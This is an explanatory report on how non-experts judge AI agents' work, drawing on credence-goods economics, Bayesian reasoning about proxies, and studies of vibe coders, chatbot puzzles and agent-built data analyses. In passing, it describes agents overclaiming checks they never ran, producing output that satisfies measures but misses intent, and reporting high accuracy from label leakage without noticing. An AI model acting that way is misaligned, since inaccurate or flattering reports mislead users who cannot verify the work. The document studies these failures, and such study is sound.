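# How non-experts judge the work of AI agents, and what agents should tell them

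## The problem of accepting work one cannot judge

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as files, a browser or a code runner, and then reports back to the person who set it. People now give agents work they could not do themselves, such as writing software, running statistical analyses, translating texts or drafting legal documents. Often they cannot check the result either, but they still have to decide whether to use it.

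A shop owner who wants customers to book appointments online might describe the app to an agent in a few sentences. When the agent says the app is ready, the owner clicks through it, books a haircut under an invented name, sees the booking appear in the calendar, and puts the app online.

The click-through could have turned up a dead button or a calendar that stayed empty. But it covered only one customer making one booking, and the app may still give the same Saturday slot to two people who press the button in the same second. The owner will eventually discover that fault, when both customers arrive for the appointment. Other faults may never be discovered. If the app shows no free appointments on a certain older phone, customers who own one will go elsewhere, and the owner will notice only that business is slow.

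The shop owner is a non-expert here, meaning someone who lacks the skill to judge a given piece of work, whatever their skill in other fields. A senior designer could quickly see what is wrong with the app's layout but would be a non-expert when judging a statistical analysis. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) also counts people as experts only when the task belongs to their own domain.

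Verification means checking work against what was asked, by a method that could show it to be wrong. A proxy is a sign that a person uses in place of judging the work itself, such as a working demo or passing tests. One act can be both, as when the owner's test booking verified that a booking can go through and then served as a proxy for everything the owner did not try. If the work has the double-booking fault, that fault is a silent miss, which is an unnoticed mistake in work that the agent submitted as finished.

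Watching the agent work would not help the owner much, even where it is possible. General-purpose agents such as OpenClaw and OpenAI's Operator browse the web, read and write files, send emails and run commands for the user. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes a situation in which the user can neither review the planned actions beforehand nor read an orderly log of them afterwards.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the difficulty to grow. In their economic model, the cost of having a machine do a task keeps falling, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience, which do not get cheaper in the same way. They note that the first AI products to catch on did things people could check in seconds, like chat replies, pictures and short bits of code. Their argument is theoretical, and they derive the size of the gap rather than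 measure it, but a booking app is already harder to check than to have a machine build.

### Credence goods and the old remedies

Economists have studied this problem in car repair and medicine. They distinguish search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge only after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. Car repairs are the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, listed "the provision of software programs", work that AI agents now do, among their prime examples.

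Economists use the term in two ways. Dulleck and colleagues assume the buyer can at least tell whether the problem has gone away. Others also apply it to goods whose benefit stays hidden, such as food sold as organic. The shop owner is somewhere between the two, since double bookings will be visible but customers lost to the old-phone fault will not. Evidence from repair markets may therefore make the position of an agent's user look better than it is.

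Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, restate the 1973 argument that these markets go wrong for two reasons. The buyer lacks the expertise to assess what is needed, and it is cheaper for the same seller to make the diagnosis and do the work. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. Sellers can also do too little, or bill for work they never did. An agent can likewise do too little, for example by building an app that can handle only one customer at a time. The agent's equivalent of billing for work it never did is an overclaim, a statement in its report that the record of its actions contradicts, such as a mention of a check that it never ran.

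A user who cannot judge an AI agent's work is in the position of a dental patient who cannot tell whether a filling is necessary. Like the dentist, the agent decides what the job requires and then does it, and it often also supplies the evidence of success. A dentist earns money on an unnecessary filling, but the user has this problem even if the agent has no such motive.

One way societies cope with credence goods is to have somebody qualified vouch for the seller. Doctors have licences, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) counts the Hippocratic oath and its counterpart in law among the protections against too little treatment. Buyers of credence goods generally trust an independent third party more than the producer, according to the economist Cathy Wessells, quoted in *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private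 Sector* (2026). An AI agent holds no professional licence to draft a court paper or analyse a trial. Its maker may publish test scores, but those are averages over other people's tasks. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) adds that certificates and disclosure labels often fail in practice, partly because sellers choose what to report.

A second opinion is one remedy, and agents seem to make it easy to get. The owner can paste the code into another AI system and ask whether it is sound. In laboratory markets that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, the option of a second opinion reduced unnecessary treatment, and it made the market more efficient when asking cost little. But among the Swiss dentists, the rate of needless recommendations fell only from 29% to 27% when the patient mentioned that an online opinion was on its way, a difference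 that chance could explain.

The owner can get plenty of second opinions from AI systems, but they lack the independence that makes a second opinion useful. In one of the theoretical models in the same review, two experts who have not made a proper diagnosis never name the same treatment, because there are infinitely many to choose from. If two experts agree, both must have diagnosed the problem properly. But AI systems can agree because their blind spots are correlated, and Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI therefore produces false confidence.

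Liability has the best experimental record. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people trade in a laboratory market where only the seller knew which of two treatments the buyer needed. In some versions, sellers had to provide a treatment good enough to solve the problem, and this rule was crucial to how well the market worked. In other versions, buyers could see which treatment they had received, though not whether it was the right one. This had a minor effect at best, although theory predicted it would work as well as liability. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a full log of an agent's actions will protect a user who cannot interpret it. Competition did not help buyers either. When sellers were not liable and buyers could not see the treatment, letting buyers choose among sellers raised the share of insufficient treatment from 53% to 73%.

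Liability law gives an agent's user some protection, at least in Europe. The new EU product liability directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (Council of the EU, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*). The law blog Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that companies cannot contract out of their liability to injured persons. But the rules concern harm to people. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a firm selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for such harm without any proof of fault, but the directive will not make it liable for lost money, such as the shop owner's loss from missing customers. A separate AI liability directive might have filled some of the gaps, but the EU withdrew the proposal, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers disagree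 about bringing such rules back.

The remaining option is reputation, which agents have plenty of. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer found no systematic effect of reputation on cheating in credence goods markets. In one study they review, undercover customers took cars to garages and said either that they were new in town and wanted a regular mechanic, or that they were about to leave. The prospect of repeat business did not improve the repairs, but it lowered the diagnosis fee, which customers could see, by about 37%. Reviews of agents have the same weakness when the reviewers are non-experts, since they can report only that the app worked when they clicked on it.

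Users may not learn much from their own experience either. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, asked people to estimate the number of dots in a picture with the help of an algorithm, and concluded that participants could not verify the algorithm's quality even after using it. The algorithm sampled only the edges of pictures whose dots were concentrated towards the middle, so it always guessed too low. In a later version of the study, *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), explaining the method made people follow the advice less without improving their guesses. Showing them the true number after each of the 16 rounds did improve their guesses. Software is very different from dot-guessing, but the same feedback is missing, since nobody tells the shop owner how many bookings there should have been. Feedback doesn't always solve the problem, however. Hanaki,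 Mao and colleagues (2026) found that people kept overpaying for algorithmic stock forecasts after repeated, detailed feedback on what the advice had been worth.

### What a sign is worth

With the older remedies weak or missing, the user falls back on proxies. How far a proxy should raise anyone's confidence is a question with an exact answer, which Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies:

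P(right | sign) = P(sign | right) P(right) / [P(sign | right) P(right) + P(sign | wrong) P(wrong)]

P(right) is the chance that the work is right before anyone has looked at it, which is the share of jobs of this kind that the agent gets right. P(wrong) is the share it gets wrong. P(sign | right) is how often the sign appears when the work is right, and P(sign | wrong) is how often it appears when the work is wrong. The left-hand side is the chance that the work is right given that the sign is there, which is what the user wants to know.

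Suppose, for illustration, that an agent builds 1,000 booking apps and gets 700 right, and that the demo runs smoothly for 95% of the right apps and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 845 apps pass the demo, of which 665 (79%) are right and 180 are wrong. An owner who could be 70% confident in the app before the demo can therefore be 79% confident after it runs smoothly. If the owners launch every app that passes, 180 faulty apps will go online.

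A failed demo, by contrast, is strong evidence that an app is wrong. Only 35 right apps fail the demo, compared with 120 wrong ones, so confidence that the app is right drops from 70% to 23%. People are correct to take a failed demo seriously, but they make a mistake when they treat a successful one as equally strong evidence that the app is right.

Changing one invented figure at a time shows where the trouble comes from:

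| Jobs that are right | Sign appears in right jobs | Sign appears in wrong jobs | Chance the work is right, given the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 60% | 79% |
| 70% | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 95% | 10% | 96% |
| 70% | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| 40% | 95% | 60% | 51% |

A proxy is useful to a non-expert only to the extent that it tends to be absent when the work is wrong. Making it rare in wrong work helps far more than making it appear in all correct work, which adds almost nothing. If it appears equally often in both, the user learns nothing by checking for it. Non-experts will find it hard to estimate how often a proxy appears in wrong work, because they need many examples of wrong work and someone who can recognise them as wrong.

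The last row shows the effect of the starting point. The same smooth demo justifies 79% confidence in an easy job but 51% in a hard one, and users are poor at telling which situation they are in. Erlei and colleagues had people choose over ten rounds whether to hand decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without information about quality, participants used the systems too little when bad ones were rare and too much when bad ones were common, and they learned only slightly over the rounds.

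The formula also gives the value of a second opinion. Suppose another AI system reviews the app and approves it. If that system approves right and wrong work at the same rates as the demo, and its errors are independent of the demo's, confidence rises from 79% to 85%. If it approves exactly the apps that pass the demo, confidence stays at 79%, no matter how many more such systems approve the app.

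Better agents do not automatically solve this problem. If the agent improves until 800 of the 1,000 apps are right, but its failures also start to look better, so that 90% of the wrong apps give a smooth demo, then 180 faulty apps still pass, as before. Catalini and colleagues expect something similar, describing agents whose output satisfies whatever people measure but misses what they wanted.

The following cases cover home-made software, a data analysis, tests that agents write for their own code, agents' reports of finished work, a translation and court papers. For each, there is a record of which sign people used to judge the work and, where someone has measured it, how often that sign misled them.

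## What people without training say they check: a survey of 162 vibe coders

The shop owner's booking app is an example of vibe coding, which means making software by describing it in plain language and judging the result mainly by running it, while reading little or none of the code. In *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe reviewed blogs, forums and technical reports about the practice. They found that speed and easy access drew people to it, and that checking tended to be informal. These sources could not show whether people without training check differently from professionals. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) reports the same researchers' survey of 162 vibe coders, a third of whom had no training in programming.

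The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of 665 people who answered the screening questions, 386 had done some vibe coding. The researchers invited 260 of them and received 181 responses. They dropped 13 incomplete questionnaires and 6 completed in under four minutes (the median was about ten), which left 162 people, 54 in each of three groups. Non-developers had no formal training or professional experience in programming. Novices had done tutorials, coursework or small projects, and professionals had written, maintained or reviewed code for a job or for research.

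People chose their own group, and their choices were a little unstable. Of the 96 people whose answers the researchers could match across four weeks, 25 changed group, though only one moved between non-developer and professional.

For most of the questionnaire, respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) about their motives, their experiences, the quality of the code and how they checked it. In a separate question, they reported how often they checked AI-generated code before using it. Of the non-developers, 46% never coded without AI. The non-developers mostly worked on hobby projects and small scripts, but 28% used vibe coding at work.

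### Similar doubts, different checks

Non-developers' median answer was "agree" to the statements that vibe-coded software is often fragile, that it looks correct but hides deeper problems, and that it is good enough for demos but not for production use. The groups did not differ by more than chance could explain on any of the six statements about quality.

That is weaker evidence of equal understanding than it sounds, because the survey could reliably detect medium-sized differences but not small ones. Fawzy and colleagues also point out that people can agree that AI code is fragile because they have heard others say so. The statements were general, and none covered particular dangers such as security holes.

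The groups differed in how often they reported checking. About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and about 45% of novices said they often do. Non-developers reported checking less often, and they were the only group in which anyone reported never checking. The paper gives no percentage for those who never check, and each person makes up almost 2% of that group of 54. Chance alone would produce differences this large between the groups about one to four times in a hundred, depending on the statistical test.

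The statements about particular habits give a more detailed picture. These are the median ratings:

| Habit | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Testing or reviewing it carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trusting code they do not fully understand | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Asking the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
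| Running the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reprompting instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Giving up on debugging because the code is incomprehensible | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the last two habits showed a statistically significant difference between groups. The typical non-developer reported testing or reviewing code carefully, but many non-developers cannot read code. They probably mean that they ran the program and looked at what it did. A professional who gives the same answer may have read the code, tried unusual inputs and run a set of tests. If so, the same rating doesn't mean that both people verified the code, because the non-developer relied on the program's visible behavior as a proxy.

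Reprompting means telling the AI that something went wrong and asking it to try again, while debugging means tracing the error to its cause. Suppose the booking app shows an appointment on the wrong day. A programmer might find that the code mishandles time zones, then look for the same mistake elsewhere. The shop owner would describe the problem, receive a new version and stop once the calendar looked right, even if reminder emails still went out with the wrong date. Fawzy and colleagues acknowledge that reprompting can be efficient, and professionals do it too. But users reprompt only when they see an error, so the errors they don't notice remain.

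Fawzy and colleagues call the overall pattern a "perception-action gap". People at every level of experience know that AI code can be flawed, but their ability to find and fix the flaws depends on experience. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis for later studies of actual behaviour.

People who spent more hours a week coding without AI reported checking more often. Each step up the scale of hours multiplied the odds of reporting more frequent checking by 1.15. Hours spent vibe coding made no detectable difference (a factor of 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.25). Once the analysis accounted for these habits, a person's group no longer predicted how often they checked. These figures give no sign that people learn to check by doing more vibe coding, though a survey taken at a single moment cannot show cause and effect.

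All of this is self-reported, so people may exaggerate how careful they are, and professionals may have a stricter idea of what counts as a check. Nobody examined the participants' software, so we can't tell from the survey how often a program that ran well was wrong.

### What people do with a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, observed behaviour directly in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants worked on seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

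Most participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

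Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Participants consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles, and the 73.2% excludes the puzzles they tried without it.

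It also overstates the harm, because many who "surrendered" would have made the same mistake unaided. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Even so, people were poor at telling good answers from bad ones. In the first experiment, those who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. If half of the chatbot's answers are right, Bayes' rule gives a 54% chance that an accepted answer is right, four percentage points higher than the chance for its answers overall.

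Participants could have checked their answers to these puzzles with a little arithmetic. Someone who has asked an agent for an app or a statistical analysis often has no such check, so the 73% is not an estimate of how often people accept faulty work from agents. That rate might be higher or lower.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use actual agents. Most of the participants used chatbots frequently, but all were new to agents. The researchers gave each person two tasks in an hour-long video session. Each task was to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, or decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants used OpenAI's Operator or Manus, another general-purpose agent, and thought aloud as they worked.

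The researchers had picked tasks they knew to be simple and feasible, and participants generally completed them. Still, 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many users did not notice anything had gone wrong. "I didn't realize it was failing," one said. Others blamed their computer's security settings or their own mistakes.

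Participants spoke kindly of the agents even when a task failed, and they rated them highly on a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Manus averaged 90.6 for making slides, and the lowest average for any combination of task and agent was 69.8. Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty may explain some of this goodwill. The questionnaire measures ease of use, and nobody graded the finished holiday plans or slides for accuracy, so the study can't be used to calculate a rate of silent misses. But it does show that people can be pleased with an agent without knowing whether it is working.

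Manus displayed a detailed log of its actions, but people found the agents' logs hard to follow because important steps were buried among minor ones. Some agents also built slides by writing code, which surprised participants who had expected ordinary slide software and made the work harder to supervise. One participant did notice that Manus had recommended courses that did not exist, an error users can catch without training by looking up the courses.

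### Whether laziness explains it

The survey gives some reason to doubt that people fail to check properly mainly because they are lazy. Non-developers, novices and professionals agreed to a similar extent that they vibe code to save time and to avoid tedious debugging. But the groups differed in how often they checked, which would be hard to explain if a wish to avoid effort were the main cause.

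Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives more support to the idea that people miss errors out of laziness. They paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery for $20, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's faulty answers, compared with 20% in the control group. This suggests that some people could catch more errors if they made the effort. But the feedback also showed participants that the chatbot made mistakes, so the experiment cannot separate a greater willingness to think from better information about the chatbot. The shop owner gets no such feedback.

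Even with pay and feedback, people solved only 46% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64% of those they had to do without it.

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the same experiments, notes that deferring to an AI may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where the AI is more accurate than people. In the mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), people who are bad at checking do best by not checking at all, even if they aren't lazy and judge the AI accurately.

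The model describes a worker who makes two choices, each represented by a number from 0 to 1. The first is d, the probability of delegating the task to an AI. The second is s, the effort spent checking the result. If the worker finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The chance that the task ends up right is

p(d, s) = (1 − d) p_w + d p_a + d (1 − p_a) φ(s) p_w

Here p_w is the worker's chance of getting the task right by hand, p_a is the AI's chance of getting it right, and φ(s) is the probability that checking with effort s exposes an error if there is one. The three terms cover tasks the worker does by hand, tasks the AI gets right, and AI errors that the worker catches and repairs. A worker with higher "verification reliability" (α) catches more errors with the same effort.

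The worker gains b from success, loses ℓ from failure, and also pays for the time spent on manual work and on checking. Once the worker has delegated the task, it is worth starting to check only if

(1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ) p_w − C_w] × φ′(0) > C_v′(0)

The left-hand side is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the value of catching an error, times how quickly the first bit of checking effort finds errors. The right-hand side is the cost of that effort. C_w is the worker's cost of doing the task by hand, which is necessary to repair an error. If this condition fails, the best amount of checking is zero.

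It follows that whether workers do best to work by hand, delegate and check, or delegate without checking depends on their abilities. Those for whom manual work takes a lot of time and effort will delegate in any case, and whether they should check depends on whether α is above a threshold.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with invented figures. The AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, success is worth 8, failure costs 6, and checking with full effort costs 1. For a worker who would pay 4 to do the task by hand, the threshold works out at α = 0.22. The model's formulas then give these results:

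| Verification reliability (α) | Best checking effort (s) | AI errors caught | Chance the task ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 34% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0.57 | 53% | 79% |

If the worker in the first row checked with full effort anyway, they would catch 17% of the AI's errors and raise the chance of success from 65% to 69%. After subtracting for redoing the work, the improvement is worth about 0.38, less than the 1 subtracted for checking, so telling this worker to be more careful would be bad advice. The stakes, b + ℓ, would have to rise from 14 to about 24 before any checking became worthwhile.

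People have less reason to check a better AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time instead of 65%, the threshold for the same worker rises from 0.22 to 0.77, so even the worker in the third row should stop checking. The work is then right more often, but nobody catches the remaining errors.

The amount of checking that is best for the worker may be bad for others. Huang and colleagues assume that an employer has more to lose than the employee, so an employee can sensibly skip checks that the employer would want. The shop's customers are in a similar position to the employer, since they suffer some of the harm from a faulty app but have no say in how carefully the owner tests it.

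The model is a theory about employees, and its authors have not tested it on people who lack the skill to do the work. They illustrated it by fitting it to 38 cases read by one clinician, and the results imply that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. Thirty-eight cases from one clinician are too little evidence to confirm the theory. The basic model also assumes that workers know how reliable the AI is. In an extension, workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much, which is a risk if using an AI inflates people's confidence, as it did in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

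The model fits the shop owner badly in one respect. The owner cannot build the app by hand, so p_w is close to zero. Under the formula, catching an error then has no value, and the owner should never check. But an owner who finds a fault can also keep the app offline or ask the agent to repair it. Either option can make checking worthwhile, but only if the owner's checks are good enough to find faults.

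The owner can still check somewhat better without becoming a programmer. In the model, α measures how much a given effort reveals, and a better check can raise it. The owner could spend an hour clicking through the app alone and never see the double-booking fault. Someone who knew about the risk could suggest pressing the button for the same Saturday slot on two phones at the same moment, which takes a minute and requires no knowledge of code.

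## A data analysis that looked finished: 20 professionals and a missing label

A data analysis is harder for a non-expert to check than a booking app, whose owner can at least press its buttons. The analysis consists of text, charts and a few scores, so a reader who cannot follow the method has little to try out and must judge it by plausibility, meaning whether it looks like the work of a competent analyst. For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Qianou Ma and colleagues had 20 professionals produce an analysis with an agent, graded the results and asked the participants what they had made.

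All 20 professionals worked at one large technology company. Five were data scientists, five were designers, five were product managers and five were software engineers. They used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in agent mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had 30 minutes and thought aloud as they worked. The task came from the company's hiring process for data scientists, in which applicants had several days to complete it and could not use AI.

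The assignment was to build a prototype model that uses data on how people spend their working time to predict which employees will leave a company. Participants had to hand in a notebook, a document that combines code, its output and written explanation. The notebook had to run from start to finish, recommend a method, show example predictions and scores, and discuss what real use would require.

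The data did not record who had left, so it lacked a label, which is the machine-learning term for what a model learns to predict. The researchers pointed this out in the brief and told participants to construct or simulate one, so inventing a label was not a mistake.

### How a model can score 95% and predict nothing

Imagine a company with 1,000 employees and a record of their weekly working hours. An agent needs some employees labeled as having left, so it writes a rule that gives this label to anyone who works more than 50 hours a week. The rule labels 150 people as having left. To make the data look more natural, the agent then switches the label of one employee in twenty at random.

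Next, the agent trains a model on the hours and invented labels of 800 of the employees. The model finds the pattern that fits best, which is the agent's own rule. The agent then tests the model on the other 200 employees, as good practice requires. The model gets about 95% of them right, and its only errors are on employees whose labels the agent switched.

This is label leakage, which means the model's inputs already contain the answer it is supposed to predict. The model only learned to identify who works more than 50 hours from a column that lists everyone's hours. Testing it on new employees does not expose the problem, because their labels came from the same rule.

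Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 employees really did leave, and that long hours had nothing to do with it. Of the 150 people the model flags, 15 left, or 10%, the same rate as in the rest of the company. Measured against the real departures, the model is right about 780 people, or 78%, while predicting that nobody would leave would be right about 90%. If long hours had driven people out, the model would have been useful, but its test score would still have been 95%, so the score doesn't show whether the model is useful.

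When Ma and colleagues tested the task beforehand, an agent working from the brief alone made this mistake by default and reported accuracy of about 90% or more. An analyst can avoid it by, for example, using only data from earlier weeks to predict a label built from later weeks. Leaving out the columns that define the label also works, but removing a computed "risk score" while keeping the columns used to calculate it does not. Even with these fixes, the leavers in the data are still invented, so the graders also gave credit for stating clearly that the scores gave no information about real departures and that the company would need personnel records before trusting the model.

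### Who noticed

Fifteen of the 20 participants trained a model. Eleven of those 15 submitted notebooks that contained leakage, and none of the 11 had noticed it.

Ma and colleagues divided participants into eight experts and twelve novices by their answers to 28 survey questions about their experience and confidence in data science, not by job title. The graders scored each notebook for completeness (whether it had the required parts) and validity (whether it handled the missing label, the model and the test soundly). The researchers also used five questions to score how well participants understood what they had built.

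| Result | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and showed example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which inputs their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Trained models with leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| People who noticed the circularity | 2 | 0 |

Novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete on average, so a manager who picked the most finished-looking notebook would have been slightly more likely to pick a novice's. The gap was larger between participants who understood their own work better, who had completed 30% of the notebook on average, and the others, who had completed 76%. Chance would rarely produce such a difference. The time limit probably explains much of it, since anyone who stopped to examine the data had less time to finish. With several days, the experts might have handed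 in notebooks that were both complete and sound.

Two designers produced complete notebooks and scored zero on understanding. One sent the agent the brief and a request for a plan, then sent only one more message, asking whether the prototype included every required output. A notebook can pass that check and still be worthless. The other designer tried to read the agent's output line by line, and the notebook scored 38% for validity. A software engineer had agents criticise each other's work and also ended up with a complete notebook with undetected leakage.

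Eight of the 20 participants could not say afterwards whether the data recorded who had left, although they had the answer in writing. Two novices submitted models without leakage, but neither showed any awareness of the problem. They had no way of knowing that their models were better than the other seven.

The grading also suggests that a second AI system is not a dependable check. The graders had another model draft the scores, then reviewed all 160 and corrected 15. Most of the corrections were to scores for the validity of the participants' models, where the AI grader sometimes missed the leakage.

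Expertise gave limited protection. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One of them handed the whole job to three helper agents, looked at none of their intermediate work and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Trained researchers also publish this kind of mistake. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's count of 648 published papers with data leakage across 30 scientific fields. Data leakage is a wider category that includes other ways of giving a model information it should not have.

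The difference in validity between experts and novices is small enough to be chance. Both people who noticed the circularity were experts, but that could also be chance. If expertise made no difference, it would happen about 15% of the time in a group of eight experts and twelve novices. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. A stronger model might also not make the same mistake. The leakage itself is much less doubtful, because the graders could see it in the notebooks.

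A second part of the study helps explain why people missed it. Without AI help, participants looked for ways to improve a plan and a finished notebook for an analysis of which employees were adopting Copilot. The researchers had planted eight flaws. Fourteen of the 20 participants noticed a flaw that was stated in the text, which was that the analysis discarded everyone who had never used Copilot. A study of adoption needs those people for comparison.

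Nobody caught either of two flaws that required comparing one part of the notebook with another. In one, the text described a cleaning step that the code did not perform. In the other, the correlations between using Copilot and time spent on meetings, email and other collaboration were about −0.005. The written interpretation explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean, but never mentioned that these results showed practically no relationship. Leakage is hard to see for the same reason. Each part of the notebook can look sensible, and the fault appears only when someone compares how the agent made the label with the data it gave the model.

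### Trust and quality

Before the session, participants answered four questions about how much they trusted AI agents and how comfortable they were handing work to them. Ma and colleagues compared the answers with later results using a rank correlation, rho, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two things are unrelated. Trust was strongly related to people's confidence in their finished work (rho = 0.68), and was also related to how engaged they felt (0.62) and how satisfied they were with their use of AI (0.53). Trust had no detectable relation to how complete or valid the notebooks were.

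In a group this small, only a fairly strong relation would show up, so trust may have had some effect on quality. Experts also tended to trust agents more, so some of the extra confidence could have come from skill. Still, a colleague could have learned little about the quality of these participants' notebooks from their confidence.

Distrust did not protect people either. The designer with the lowest trust score in the study rated her confidence in the result at 1 out of 5, and her notebook scored 38% for validity. "I don't know how to do this and so I feel uncomfortable," she said about asking the AI to do it. Her doubts were justified, but they did not help her find the fault.

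In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured the link between confidence and quality more directly, by planting the faults themselves. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each used an agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

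The fault remained in 43 of the 71 cases with a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43 (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people had fixed the fault and 4.12 when they had not.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking of their own beyond the automatic checks, but in 23 cases they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this fault, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

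In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have shown them the fault, but in five of these they did not realise what it showed. The share of faults fixed rose with programming experience, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced programmers. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative than their confidence. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the fault and 3.49 when they missed it. But the ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other. People who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not necessarily check more than others.

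People's trust in an AI system's work may come partly from its work on other tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The system had a different, fixed accuracy for each task. People who ended one task with an estimate of the system's accuracy 10 percentage points higher than other people's began the next, unrelated task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. As they saw results, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. They relied on the system largely according to these estimates.

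Participants in that experiment saw results they could learn from. A product manager who has seen an agent write good emails may trust it more when it models employee departures, but the only result visible there is a misleading accuracy score.

### Plans that read well

An agent can also show its plan before it starts, which should give the user a chance to stop a mistake. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. The agent wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out in a simulation. Three plans were correct (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan), and three had flaws (exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair). Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

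Among the 127 participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, depending on the task and group, and 81% to 97% trusted each correct one. The average was 87% for both the three flawed plans and the three correct ones, so you could not tell from participants' trust which plans were flawed.

The currency task shows that a sensible plan can have a flaw that is easy to miss. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both trades under one main step, but this agent turned each main step into a single action, so it bought the euros and never made the second trade. In the group that could not intervene in the plan or its execution, 89% trusted this plan, and it failed every time.

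This was a harsh test of judgment. Participants had learned the rule of one action per step in a tutorial, but nothing in the plan would look wrong to someone who had forgotten it. The researchers' ratings of the plans also did not always match the results. In the same group, the flawed credit card plan produced the right outcome 78% of the time. The trip plan, which the researchers rated as correct, did so only 6% of the time because the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary, yet 81% of the group trusted that plan.

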